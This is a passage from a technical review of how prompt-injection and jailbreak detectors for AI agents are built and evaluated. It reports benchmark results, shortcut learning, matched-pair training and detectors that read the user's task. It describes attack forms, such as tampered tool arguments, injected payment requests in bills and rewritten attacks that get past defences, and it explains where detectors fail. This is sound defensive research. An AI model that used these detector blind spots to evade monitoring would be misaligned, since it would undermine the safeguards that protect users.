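Separating the tasks greatly lowered the scores. Zavrak trained the same graph network on a random split, which can put sessions from one task in both the training and test sets.

| Features | Tasks kept separate, AUROC | Random split, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

With the random split, a detector that uses only metadata seems to perform well. Zavrak attributes this to memorisation, because different tasks use different tools and a classifier can learn to recognise the task. Recognising the task would help because tasks with more tools can have a larger share of attacks. Fu and colleagues wrote two groups of attack templates for each tool and combined them in every possible way, so a task that uses $n$ tools has up to $2^{2n} - 1$ attacks, which is 3 for one tool and 63 for three. Each task has at most eight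 benign sessions, one for each language model that performed it. If all the attacks and benign sessions are in the data, attacks make up 27% of the sessions in a one-tool task and 89% in a three-tool task. A classifier that has learned which tools belong to which task can therefore guess the label fairly well without any information about the attack.

Keeping the tasks separate removes most of this advantage, but other shortcuts may remain. The 58 groups of templates cover only 29 tools, and Fu and colleagues deliberately used identical injected content for each tool throughout the benchmark. If a calendar tool is in both a training task and a test task, the same false calendar entry can be in both sets. MiniLM gives identical strings identical embeddings, which a decision tree can isolate with a few cut-offs. This may partly explain why the tree methods did so much better than logistic regression.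 Splitting the data by tool or by template would show how much of the 0.975 depends on test text that is also in the training set.

The identity of the agent's model is another possible shortcut. Eight language models produced the benign sessions, but all the attacked sessions came from one of them, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify GLM-4-Flash among the benign sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. But the test did not include the embeddings, which could well be affected by how a model writes search queries or file names. There were too few benign GLM-4-Flash sessions to repeat the experiment with that model alone.

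### When only the arguments change

For one of the three runs, Zavrak broke down GraphSAGE's recall by what the attack had changed. The counts are calculated from the percentages.

| What the attack changed | Attacks caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and results | 458 of 527 | 86.9% |
| Results only | 63 of 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 21 of 57 | 36.8% |

With just 57 cases, the true recall for attacks on arguments could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 50%, and the uncertainty is larger if many cases share a template. But the difference in recall between these attacks and the other two kinds is too big to be chance.

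An altered result can contain something rarely found in a genuine one, such as an instruction to the agent. An altered argument is often just a different value of the same kind, such as Zavrak's examples of another file path and another paper's identifier on a preprint server. Most of the argument string stays the same, including the field names, so most of the token vectors that MiniLM averages stay nearly the same. If the embeddings of the original and altered arguments have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.95)}$, or about 0.32. If the session has three calls and the attack changes one, averaging over the calls reduces the shift in the session vector to about 0.11.

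Tree methods can use small shifts if the shifts have a consistent direction, but these don't. A user who wants a different paper changes the identifier in the same way as an attacker does. The tool then returns the paper that matches the new identifier, so the call looks normal. Only the user's request shows that the paper is the wrong one, and the detector doesn't read that request.

Some substitutions do leave traces. An agent might search for one paper and then download another, or a path might lead to a password file. This could explain why GraphSAGE caught more than a third of these attacks while flagging about a tenth of benign sessions. Zavrak did not publish the same breakdown for XGBoost, so whether XGBoost's higher overall recall extends to altered arguments is unclear.

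The mix of attacks in RAS-Eval raises the overall recall. About 82% of the attacks change both arguments and results. Zavrak calls this kind the most common in practice, but its share in RAS-Eval comes mostly from combining the templates in every possible way. If each tool has one template group for arguments and one for results, 49 of the 63 combinations for three tools change both. The run in the table had an overall recall of 82%, but it would have been 69% with equal numbers of the three kinds of attack.

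### A harder set of sessions

Zavrak also trained and tested the detector on *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic sessions, about half of them unsafe. The AUROC was 0.784 for the random forest, 0.762 for GraphSAGE, 0.758 for XGBoost, 0.743 for logistic regression and 0.729 for the linear support vector machine. The tree methods' large advantage on RAS-Eval almost disappeared on *ATBench*, which would make sense if the advantage came from repeated templates.

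ATBench is harder partly because the same language model wrote both safe and unsafe variants of the same scenario, so the topic gives little indication of the label. The sessions also use nearly 2,000 different tools, compared with 34 in the RAS-Eval data.

Its labels also record whether the agent failed, not whether the text is malicious. A session is labeled unsafe if the agent failed, and safe if there was no risk or the agent handled it correctly. A session containing a prompt injection can therefore be labeled safe because the agent ignored it, and a session with no attacker can be labeled unsafe because the agent made a bad plan. A perfect classifier of malicious text would get both wrong under these labels.

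Zavrak split ATBench at random, reasoning that its sessions have no tasks in common. But the two variants in each pair share a scenario, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Recognising the task helped the classifier on RAS-Eval, but it could hurt on ATBench because the most similar training session may have the opposite label.

ATBench is also difficult for large language models. GPT-5.4, given the entire session and no training examples, was correct in 73.7% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 76.4%. The random forest's recall of 61% and false-positive rate of 21% correspond to an accuracy of about 70%, although it used a small frozen encoder and received only the beginning of each argument and result. It had the advantage of training on about 700 sessions from the same generator, and it was tested on subsets of the benchmark.

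A third dataset combines the sessions from both benchmarks with 832 benign ones from another source. XGBoost's AUROC on it was 0.986, higher than on either benchmark alone. Zavrak cautions that the classifier may have learned to recognise the source of the added sessions, all of which are benign.

### How many labelled sessions a frozen encoder needs

To measure how many labels a classifier on frozen embeddings needs, Zavrak trained a graph network on different shares of the labelled sessions.

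| Share of labels used | RAS-Eval, AUROC | ATBench, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.584 | 0.508 |
| 5% | 0.707 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.635 |
| 25% | 0.827 | 0.681 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| 100% | 0.944 | 0.733 |

Zavrak reports that 10% of the labels is enough to reach 85% to 96% of the full AUROC, depending on the dataset, and considers this practical for a first deployment. But random guessing, which needs no labels, already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, 10% of the labels gives about 68% of the possible gain on RAS-Eval and 58% on ATBench. On RAS-Eval, 10% of the labels is roughly 350 sessions, most of them attacks, and a company that has just started to use agents is unlikely to have recorded 300 attacks.

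Benign sessions are much easier to collect than attack sessions, so Zavrak also tried pretraining the graph network on them without attack labels. The program made two altered copies of each session by hiding some features and removing some links, then trained the network to place the copies close together and different sessions apart. This gave no reliable advantage. With 10% of the labels on RAS-Eval, the pretrained network scored 0.686, compared with 0.800 when trained from scratch. The pretraining trains the network to distinguish benign sessions from one another, and much of the difference between them is presumably topic, as in E5's pretraining.

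The same network scored 0.944 here with all the labels, but 0.891 in the earlier comparison, which used different training and test tasks. That difference of 0.05 is twice the gap between the best and worst graph networks, so their ranking means very little.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders on the same data

Zavrak did not fine-tune MiniLM and suggests adapting an encoder to tool-call text as future work. So far, direct comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned encoders have used other kinds of text, and their results conflict.

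*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned BERT detected jailbreaks much better than a classifier trained on frozen BERT features. Over 30 random splits of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, logistic regression on the frozen features had an average AUROC of 0.912 and missed 19% of the jailbreaks, while fine-tuned BERT scored 0.997 and missed 1.7%. Even a tree method using only TF-IDF word frequencies did better than the frozen features, with an AUROC of 0.987. BERT is a weak frozen encoder, though, and a model trained to produce sentence embeddings, such as MiniLM or E5, might have come closer to the fine-tuned result.

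*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compared three retrained prompt-injection detectors on the same 8,002 texts. PIShield, a probe with 4,097 weights on a frozen model's features, had the best overall scores. Fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 raised its recall from 14% to 93%, but the detector then flagged 47% of benign text from Wikipedia. PIGuard, another fine-tuned encoder, developed the same problem, but PIShield did not. The paper attributes these false positives to fine-tuning a whole encoder on this amount of data.

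The length of training also seems to matter. After one pass over the training data, Prompt Guard 2 caught 88% of the attacks and flagged none of the Wikipedia text. After three passes, its recall was only five points higher, and it did flag Wikipedia text. Stopping early might have been enough to avoid these false positives. PIShield's features also have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 384 for MiniLM's embeddings, so its result may not apply to a small frozen encoder.

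The ranking can also depend on the test set. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, fine-tuned encoders did best on texts like their training data, but TF-IDF classifiers did best on a test with hard negatives from outside the training distribution.

When labels are very scarce, fine-tuning may make no difference. *Signals and Queries* (2026) trained one classifier per policy, with 20 examples each, to find relevant context for an agent. SetFit on MiniLM scored one point lower than logistic regression on frozen MiniLM on both reported measures, and much larger frozen embedding models did about as well as MiniLM. Accuracy was limited by how well the 20 examples covered the texts that each policy applied to.

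## Experiments with matched examples and added context

A classifier can only learn distinctions that are present in its training examples and inputs, whether its encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. It can confuse an attack with a routine operation when two texts on the same subject have nearly the same embedding, when a benign command is worded like an attack, or when the fact that determines the label is not in the text. In 2026, several groups tried to reduce this confusion by choosing training pairs more carefully or by also giving the classifier the user's task.

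### Contrastive training and class prototypes

Qiu and Li fine-tuned the sentence encoder MPNet with the CoSENT loss, using about 16,000 pairs for each of four benchmarks. They classified the embeddings with a logistic-regression head and, separately, by distance to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes.

| Benchmark | Prototypes, original encoder | Prototypes, fine-tuned encoder | Head, fine-tuned encoder |
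|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (single prompts) | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak (single prompts) | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs (jailbreak attempts, as complete prompts) | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning improved the head less than it improved the prototypes, so MPNet's embeddings evidently already captured much of the distinction between harmful and benign prompts.

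On WildGuardMix, Qiu and Li used 15,846 labelled examples for the prototypes and 51,846 for the head. The difference is a separate training set of 36,000 that they gave only to the head. They did not train a head on the smaller set, so the saving may not be specific to prototypes. They also report a higher AUROC on WildJailbreak than Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 (0.990 versus 0.728), but Llama Guard was not trained on that benchmark.

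Trained on one benchmark and tested on another, the prototypes averaged 72% accuracy over 12 combinations and the head averaged 70%. Two of the combinations pair benchmarks that share some prompts, and excluding them lowers the averages to 68% and 66%. Over all 12, the prototypes raised fewer false alarms (33% versus 47%) but missed more harmful inputs (26% versus 17%). The average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.769 and 0.764, so most of the difference in error rates comes from where the thresholds were set.

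TomGibbs provides the most direct test of whether detectors respond to purpose or wording, because some of its conversations contain harmful or toxic vocabulary but have a harmless aim. The prototype detector was run at each turn on the conversation so far. It flagged none of the 168 completely benign conversations but 45% of the 160 harmless conversations with harmful vocabulary, so wording still had a strong effect. The head flagged every conversation, but this is little evidence about heads in general, because its threshold came from complete prompts and the test used partial conversations. At an earlier stage of training, the prototype detector also flagged every conversation.

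Random pairs of harmful and benign prompts rarely contain close look-alikes. For *injection-aware-mpnet*, the Hugging Face user goodwiinz added benign texts that contain words such as "ignore" and twice as many pairs that contrast these texts with injections. The detector flagged 2.8% of 247 such benign texts and none of another 79. It did much worse on long web pages, where it caught 51% of attacks and flagged 24% of benign pages. There is no result for the same encoder without the added pairs, so these results are only weak evidence that the pairs help.

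### Different wording, same aim

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to give similar embeddings to questions that could serve the same aim, even when they share little wording. For example, questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration could all serve one robotics project. They designed the encoder for a monitor that finds a user's earlier questions with the same aim and passes them to a language model, which judges whether the aim is harmful.

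The encoder is a MiniLM with 22 million weights. Each positive pair consists of two questions that serve the same aim, and questions for other aims in the batch are the negative examples. The training data covers 1,548 aims, half of them harmful, with three machine-written rewordings of each question. It also includes another 600 harmful aims.

The test set has 2,005 reworded questions for 334 aims, none of which were in the training data. For each question, Liao and colleagues measured what share of the other questions with the same aim were among its ten nearest neighbours.

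| Encoder | Share found |
|---|---|
| Original MiniLM | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, over 25 times larger | 58.8% |
| MiniLM trained on same-aim pairs only | 59.2% |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM | 64.9% |

About half of the gain over the original MiniLM came from ordinary contrastive training on the same-aim pairs. The rest came from the extra data and from a loss that compares each question with more wrong partners. The monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, received each question with its five nearest neighbours. It recognised 76.5% of the questions with a harmful aim when using IntentAlign-MiniLM, up from 68.9% with the original MiniLM. Precision was 91% with IntentAlign-MiniLM and 92% with the original.

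IntentAlign-MiniLM did worse when questions on similar subjects had different aims. Among 50,000 real chatbot queries, the nearest neighbour had the right aim for 95.7% of the test questions. After Liao and colleagues added five close neighbours with other aims for each question, this fell to 77.2%. The original MiniLM also lost 18.5 points, from 88.2% to 69.7%, so the training raised accuracy without making the encoder any less sensitive to this kind of interference. (They chose the added neighbours using IntentAlign-MiniLM's own embeddings, which probably made the test harder for it than for the other encoders.)

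The choice of wrong partners may explain the result. Most of the other aims in a batch are presumably on other subjects, so the encoder learns little about separating two aims on the same subject, as in E5's pretraining. The training also pushes two different harmful aims apart, just as it does a harmful and a benign one. The embeddings therefore represent aims better than before, but a separate step is still needed to identify which aims are malicious.

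### The same tool result without the injection

A matched negative puts that missing pressure on the classifier directly. Suppose an attack has the embedding $e^+$ and the same text without the injection has $e^-$. A linear head with weights $w$ gives them scores that differ by

$$w \cdot (e^+ - e^-)$$

Any feature that the two embeddings share cancels out, so the head can't use the subject to tell them apart and has to rely on the change that the injection makes.

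Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this kind of training on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Their classifiers are linear probes on the internal activations of six open language models, read just before the agent acts. Because they did not use an embedding model, their results are more relevant to the choice of training data than to embedding models.

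Probes of this kind usually learn only from attacked runs. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same runs. But AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer. A logistic regression on seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest result, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the text.

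Kale and Vishwanath added runs without attacks, which include a match for each attack at the same moment in the same task, without the injection. They also added harmless look-alikes. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill that contains a formatted message, supposedly from the user, asking for an extra transfer. The look-alike has the same formatting but only reports that a planning review has moved to Friday. A third addition, the attacker's request in plain text, stops the probe from relying on the formatting to recognise attacks.

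The table gives the six models' median share of texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The middle column in each group uses the same classifier as the matched version, but with only the usual data.

| Text | Seen apps, usual probe | Seen apps, new classifier | Seen apps, matched data | New apps, usual probe | New apps, new classifier | New apps, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% | 70% | 39% | 6% |
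| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 90% | 81% | 33% | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plainly worded attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 89% | 58% |

For applications that appeared in the training data, false alarms on clean twins fell from 80% to 17%, and two-thirds of that drop came from the change in data rather than the change in classifier. The probe still caught nearly all the plainly worded attacks. False alarms also fell on harmless instructions to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, even though none of the training sets contained such instructions.

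In new applications, the share of plainly worded attacks caught fell from 95% to 58%. Part of the drop occurred because the probe gave lower scores overall, so fewer attacks reached the threshold. It actually ranked these attacks better against their clean twins, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. But resetting the threshold doesn't reverse the whole drop. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of the new application's normal tool results, the matched probe caught 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the usual probe caught 87%.

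The negative examples have to match the attacks closely. In a separate comparison on seen applications, adding clean twins to the training set reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs reduced them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the classifier still flagged 37% of clean twins. Training sets need both twins and look-alikes because each removes a different shortcut.

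Kale and Vishwanath also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the latest tool result alone, which is closer to how an embedding classifier would work. In applications seen during training, using the matched data cut its false alarms on benign look-alikes from 81% to 4%, but also lowered its recall on plainly worded attacks from 92% to 85%. In new applications, neither training set enabled it to catch any of those attacks at the default threshold. An embedding model might handle unfamiliar wording better, but this experiment didn't include one.

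Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, used matched pairs on a larger scale to fine-tune a text classifier. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present, and trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on 29,500 of them. Their loss adds a term for each pair to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)}\right)$$

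where $f$ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, $x^+$ is the attacked page, $x^-$ is the clean one and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, the term is 1.31 if both pages get the same score and 0.13 if the attacked page scores 3 higher.

On HTML pages from the remaining pairs, the classifier had an F1 of 98.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to detect injections, had an F1 of 91.6% and a false-positive rate of 14.3%. The classifier's lead was smaller on Markdown versions of the same pages, where its F1 was 93.3% and its false-positive rate was 7.4%. Chen and colleagues do not report results for the same model trained on unpaired pages, so it is unclear how much the pairing contributed beyond the advantage of training on thousands of pages from the same collection.

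### One sentence, two tasks

Removing an injection changes the text, so a classifier can learn the difference from the text alone. In other cases, the text is the same and only the user's task differs. Even without an injection, the bill in Kale and Vishwanath's banking example asks the reader to pay by bank transfer. The request is legitimate because the user asked the agent to pay the bill. If the user had only asked where to send the bill, an agent that followed the same sentence would spend money without permission, which is what the sender of a fake bill wants.

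*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls an injection "on-topic" if it seeks an unauthorised change to the information or actions in the user's task, and notes that input classifiers must distinguish such instructions from legitimate task content. Off-topic injections can also be hard to recognise if they sound harmless. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the ProtectAI v2 detector scored one such instruction 0.523 on its own but only 0.070 inside a document, even though its placement in the document made it an injection.

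A classifier therefore needs the task as an input, and it has to relate the task to the text. Consider two sentences in a bill and two possible tasks:

| Sentence in the bill | User: "Pay this bill" | User: "Forward this bill to the right department" |
|---|---|---|
| "Please pay by transfer to the account below" | Legitimate | Unauthorised |
| "Please forward this to the address below" | Unauthorised | Legitimate |

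If a developer embeds the task and the sentence separately, joins the two vectors and trains a linear head, the score is a sum, $f(\text{task}) + g(\text{sentence})$. To classify all four cases correctly, this score must be negative for the two legitimate cases and positive for the two unauthorised ones. No choice of weights can achieve this. The two legitimate cases together contain each task and each sentence once, and so do the two unauthorised cases, so both pairs have the same total score, which can't be both negative and positive. The classifier needs a head that can model interactions between the two vectors, or an encoder that processes the task and the sentence together.

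### A classifier that reads the task

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* uses both. To put each sentence $s_j$ in context, its frozen encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, embeds the user's query $q$ followed by the whole tool result $s$, and does the same again with the sentence removed. The head receives the difference together with the embedding of the sentence alone:

$$\left[\,\phi(s_j)\;;\;\phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\,\right]$$

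where $\phi$ is the encoder and $s_{-j}$ is the result without sentence $j$. The second half measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of everything else. A result with 50 sentences takes 101 encodings, but the agent's total running time rose by only about 5% on the more complex of two benchmarks.

The training set has 24,665 sentences. A language model wrote clean documents, user queries and malicious instructions in separate steps, based on examples from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel applications. A program inserted the instructions at random positions between sentences. In use, the detector deletes the sentences it flags before the agent reads the rest.

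The paper compares the detector with ten other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and tools that were not in the training data. The table shows a selection, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and one fixed attack template. "Tasks completed" is measured on runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded |
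|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 36.7% | 48.4% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT, a rule-based system | 49.1% | 2.5% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Context-aware classifier | 57.6% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% |

The context-aware classifier stopped about as many attacks as PIGuard and DRIFT did, and interfered less with ordinary work. When another program rewrote the attacks to get past each defence, 8.0% of them succeeded against the context-aware classifier on AgentDojo and 8.6% on AgentDyn.

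The contribution of the user's query is less clear. On AgentDojo, leaving out the query or the surrounding text made little difference. On AgentDyn, leaving out the query reduced the share of tasks completed from 36.7% to 28.3% and raised the share of successful attacks from 3.5% to 7.9%. Leaving out the surrounding text reduced the share of tasks completed to 16.7%.

These differences may partly be noise. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes it delete fewer sentences, which should help the agent, but the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. This unexpected 13-point drop is larger than the 8-point effect of removing the query.

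The training labels are a more basic problem. The program paired every query written for a document with every poisoned version of that document. It labelled the inserted sentences malicious and the original ones benign, whatever the query was. No sentence in a document was benign under one query and malicious under another, so the training data gave the classifier little from which to learn the distinction in the bill example. The query could still help by indicating which content to expect.

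A better training set would include the same sentence with both labels, depending on the user's instruction. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) has a similar dataset of 6,168 screenshot pairs. Each pair shows the same page with text added in the same place and style, but one text requests something the user's instruction legitimately calls for, while the other diverges from the instruction. Changing the instruction instead of the text would produce pairs in which the same sentence has both labels.

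The remedies therefore address different causes of confusion. Contrastive training can separate attacks from benign texts on the same subject if its pairs include both, and clean twins supply such pairs. Benign look-alikes reduce false alarms caused by wording. If only the user's authorisation differs, the classifier needs the task as an input and training examples whose labels change with the task.

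## Tests on unseen sources and audits of benchmarks

If a dataset takes its benign text from company emails and chatbot questions, and its attacks from role-play jailbreaks and poisoned tool results in JSON, a classifier can label every text correctly just by recognising its source. For example, it can learn that text with an email header is always benign and text with a curly bracket is always malicious. A random split doesn't expose this shortcut, because all four sources appear in both the training set and the test set. The perfect scores on 142 tool descriptions came from a split of this kind.

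A leave-one-dataset-out test does expose the shortcut. The researcher trains the classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every dataset. If the JSON attacks are left out, the classifier has had no chance to learn that curly brackets mean malicious. It can catch these attacks only if it learned something from the jailbreaks that also applies to them. (Zavrak's separation of tasks works in the same way within one benchmark.)

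Holding out a source for testing requires at least two sources for each class. Leaving MCPTox out of the tool-description experiment, for example, would have left no attacks to train on. Many datasets also contain only attacks or only benign texts. Researchers can measure recall on the attack datasets and the false-positive rate on the benign ones, but they must pool scores from different rounds to calculate an AUROC.

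### Eighteen datasets, held out in turn

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports this test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts. The texts include jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, injections in emails and tool results, and benign emails and chatbot prompts. Fomin merged two datasets, which left 17 datasets and 17 rounds. Eleven of the 17 contain only one class, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to know the label.

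The classifiers are logistic regressions on the internal activations of four chat models, so the results are not direct evidence about embedding models. For comparison, Fomin also ran ordinary cross-validation, which splits the texts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

| Chat model | Cross-validation, AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out, AUROC | Gap in points |
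|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama's activations, a randomly chosen attack scored below a randomly chosen benign text 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on unseen datasets.

Part of the gap may come from pooling, because a different classifier scores each held-out dataset. If one classifier gives higher scores overall than another, a benign text from one round can score above an attack from another, even when each classifier ranks its own texts well. Fomin notes that the best threshold varies widely between rounds, so this probably happened to some extent.

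Accuracy on single datasets doesn't depend on pooling, and it fell too. The Llama classifier flagged 0.8% of emails from the Enron company archive when other Enron emails were in its training set, and 17.4% when none were. It missed 0.5% of the password-extraction attempts in the Mosscap dataset in the first case and 20.6% in the second. On a dataset called SafeGuard, however, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it.)

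Cross-validation also did not predict which new attacks a classifier would catch. The Llama classifier and the smaller Qwen classifier both scored almost perfectly under cross-validation, but when Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of them and the Qwen classifier caught none.

Even this test can be too easy if two datasets are alike. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so when one was held out, the classifier could still learn from the other. Recall on the two was 71% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 45% when both were held out together.

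Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used a stricter version that holds out one source of attacks and one source of benign texts in each round. One classifier then scores both, which avoids the pooling problem. Six sources of direct attacks and four of benign text give 24 rounds. Narendra also screened the sources for overlap, accepting a dataset only if at most 5% of its texts shared a run of 13 words with other datasets of its class and at most 5% had a near-paraphrase in those datasets (an MPNet cosine similarity of 0.85 or more).

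Narendra's classifiers take as input the hidden states of guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On the unseen sources, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign texts classified as benign) was 16.4 points higher than the guard models' own. Training on some sources can therefore still improve classification on others.

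### Features that identify the dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as the layout of an email. A logistic regression on these features identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

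Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the malice classifier depended on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight with dataset $i$ left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that a feature's weight hardly changes, whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. If features with a retention of 0.5 or lower count as shortcuts, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

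These percentages don't establish that shortcuts cause the gap in AUROC. A feature's weight can also shrink because the classifier relies on a correlated feature instead. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated.

Removing the information that identifies a dataset doesn't reliably help either. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from, then retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, and on average it fell slightly. Some of the features that identify a dataset of poisoned tool results are presumably the malicious instructions themselves, so deleting them also removes information the classifier needs. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting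 the datasets and training a classifier to hide the source, changed average accuracy by no more than a point.

Embeddings also carry information about a text's source. In the same collection, Fomin found an average text-embedding similarity of 0.635 between texts from the same dataset and 0.545 between texts from different ones. A preliminary experiment in *Confidently Wrong* used a design closer to those in this field, with a decision-tree classifier trained on sentence embeddings of direct prompt injections and ordinary prompts. On emails and tables from another benchmark, the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.62 and flagged nearly every benign document, because it had learned to recognise the kind of text it was trained on and treated everything else as an attack.

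### Released detectors on unfamiliar text

Fomin also tested detectors that companies had released, without retraining them. The table shows their results on indirect attacks, which are injections in emails, documents and tool results. The figures for ProtectAI and Deepset come from a separate comparison.

| Detector | Indirect attacks caught | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
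| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset's detector | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's classifier on unseen datasets, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 raises few false alarms, so a lower threshold could improve its recall, but Fomin reports that the activation classifier still does better when both have the same false-positive rate. A language-model judge is also hard to rank from one result. With different prompts, Llama 3.1 8B caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks, and the prompt with the highest recall also flagged 18.9% of benign texts.

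A low score on one benchmark doesn't predict a low score on another, though. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen released detectors on text that an agent would actually receive. Two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (which simulates customer service), supply the correct tool calls for each task. Running those calls without attacks gives outputs that are certainly benign. When the calls are run again with attacks planted in the data, the outputs that change are the injected ones. The table gives recall for five of the detectors at a 1% false-positive rate. For comparison, it includes results on BIPIA, an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code answers.

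| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard scores best on BIPIA but misses almost every attack on AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.01), and even their rankings on the two agent benchmarks are only weakly correlated (0.28). False-positive rates are more consistent between the agent benchmarks (0.67).

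PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. The data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails with an attack inserted. BIPIA's test half uses the same kinds of attack in the same kinds of document. None of the test attacks appear in those inputs, so this is not leakage in the usual sense.

Detectors seem to benefit less from having trained on an attack's wording than from having trained on the kind of text that surrounds it. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, as short standalone prompts. When *Passing the Test You Trained On* placed the InjecAgent attacks in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although a search found none of their attack text in its training sources. It had trained on other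 documents and tool responses with planted instructions. This evidence is only suggestive, because just nine attacks were new to PIGuard and Horizon-Labs differs from the other detectors in more than its data. It is still a good reason to train a classifier of tool text on examples in the format that the agent's tools return.

Hard negatives have a similar limitation. *PIDS-Bench* includes 600 benign prompts that people wrote to resemble injections and 872 benign security-related prompts from public collections. Training on hard negatives like the first group removed almost all the false alarms on that group but left most of the false alarms on the public prompts, and adding more of these negatives didn't help.

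Detectors do sometimes transfer well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* trained a detector on Enron emails and tested it on four other collections, including Wikipedia and general web text. Its AUROC was at least 0.9996 on all of them. Every collection supplied both benign texts and texts with injections, so the collection a text came from did not help predict its label. But the test was easier because every text was cut to 100 words and the injections were presumably of the same kind throughout.

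### The audit of CASCADE

Most published evaluations don't include enough detail for an outsider to find such problems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published CASCADE's decision on each of the 5,000 texts they used to test it, and then audited their own results.

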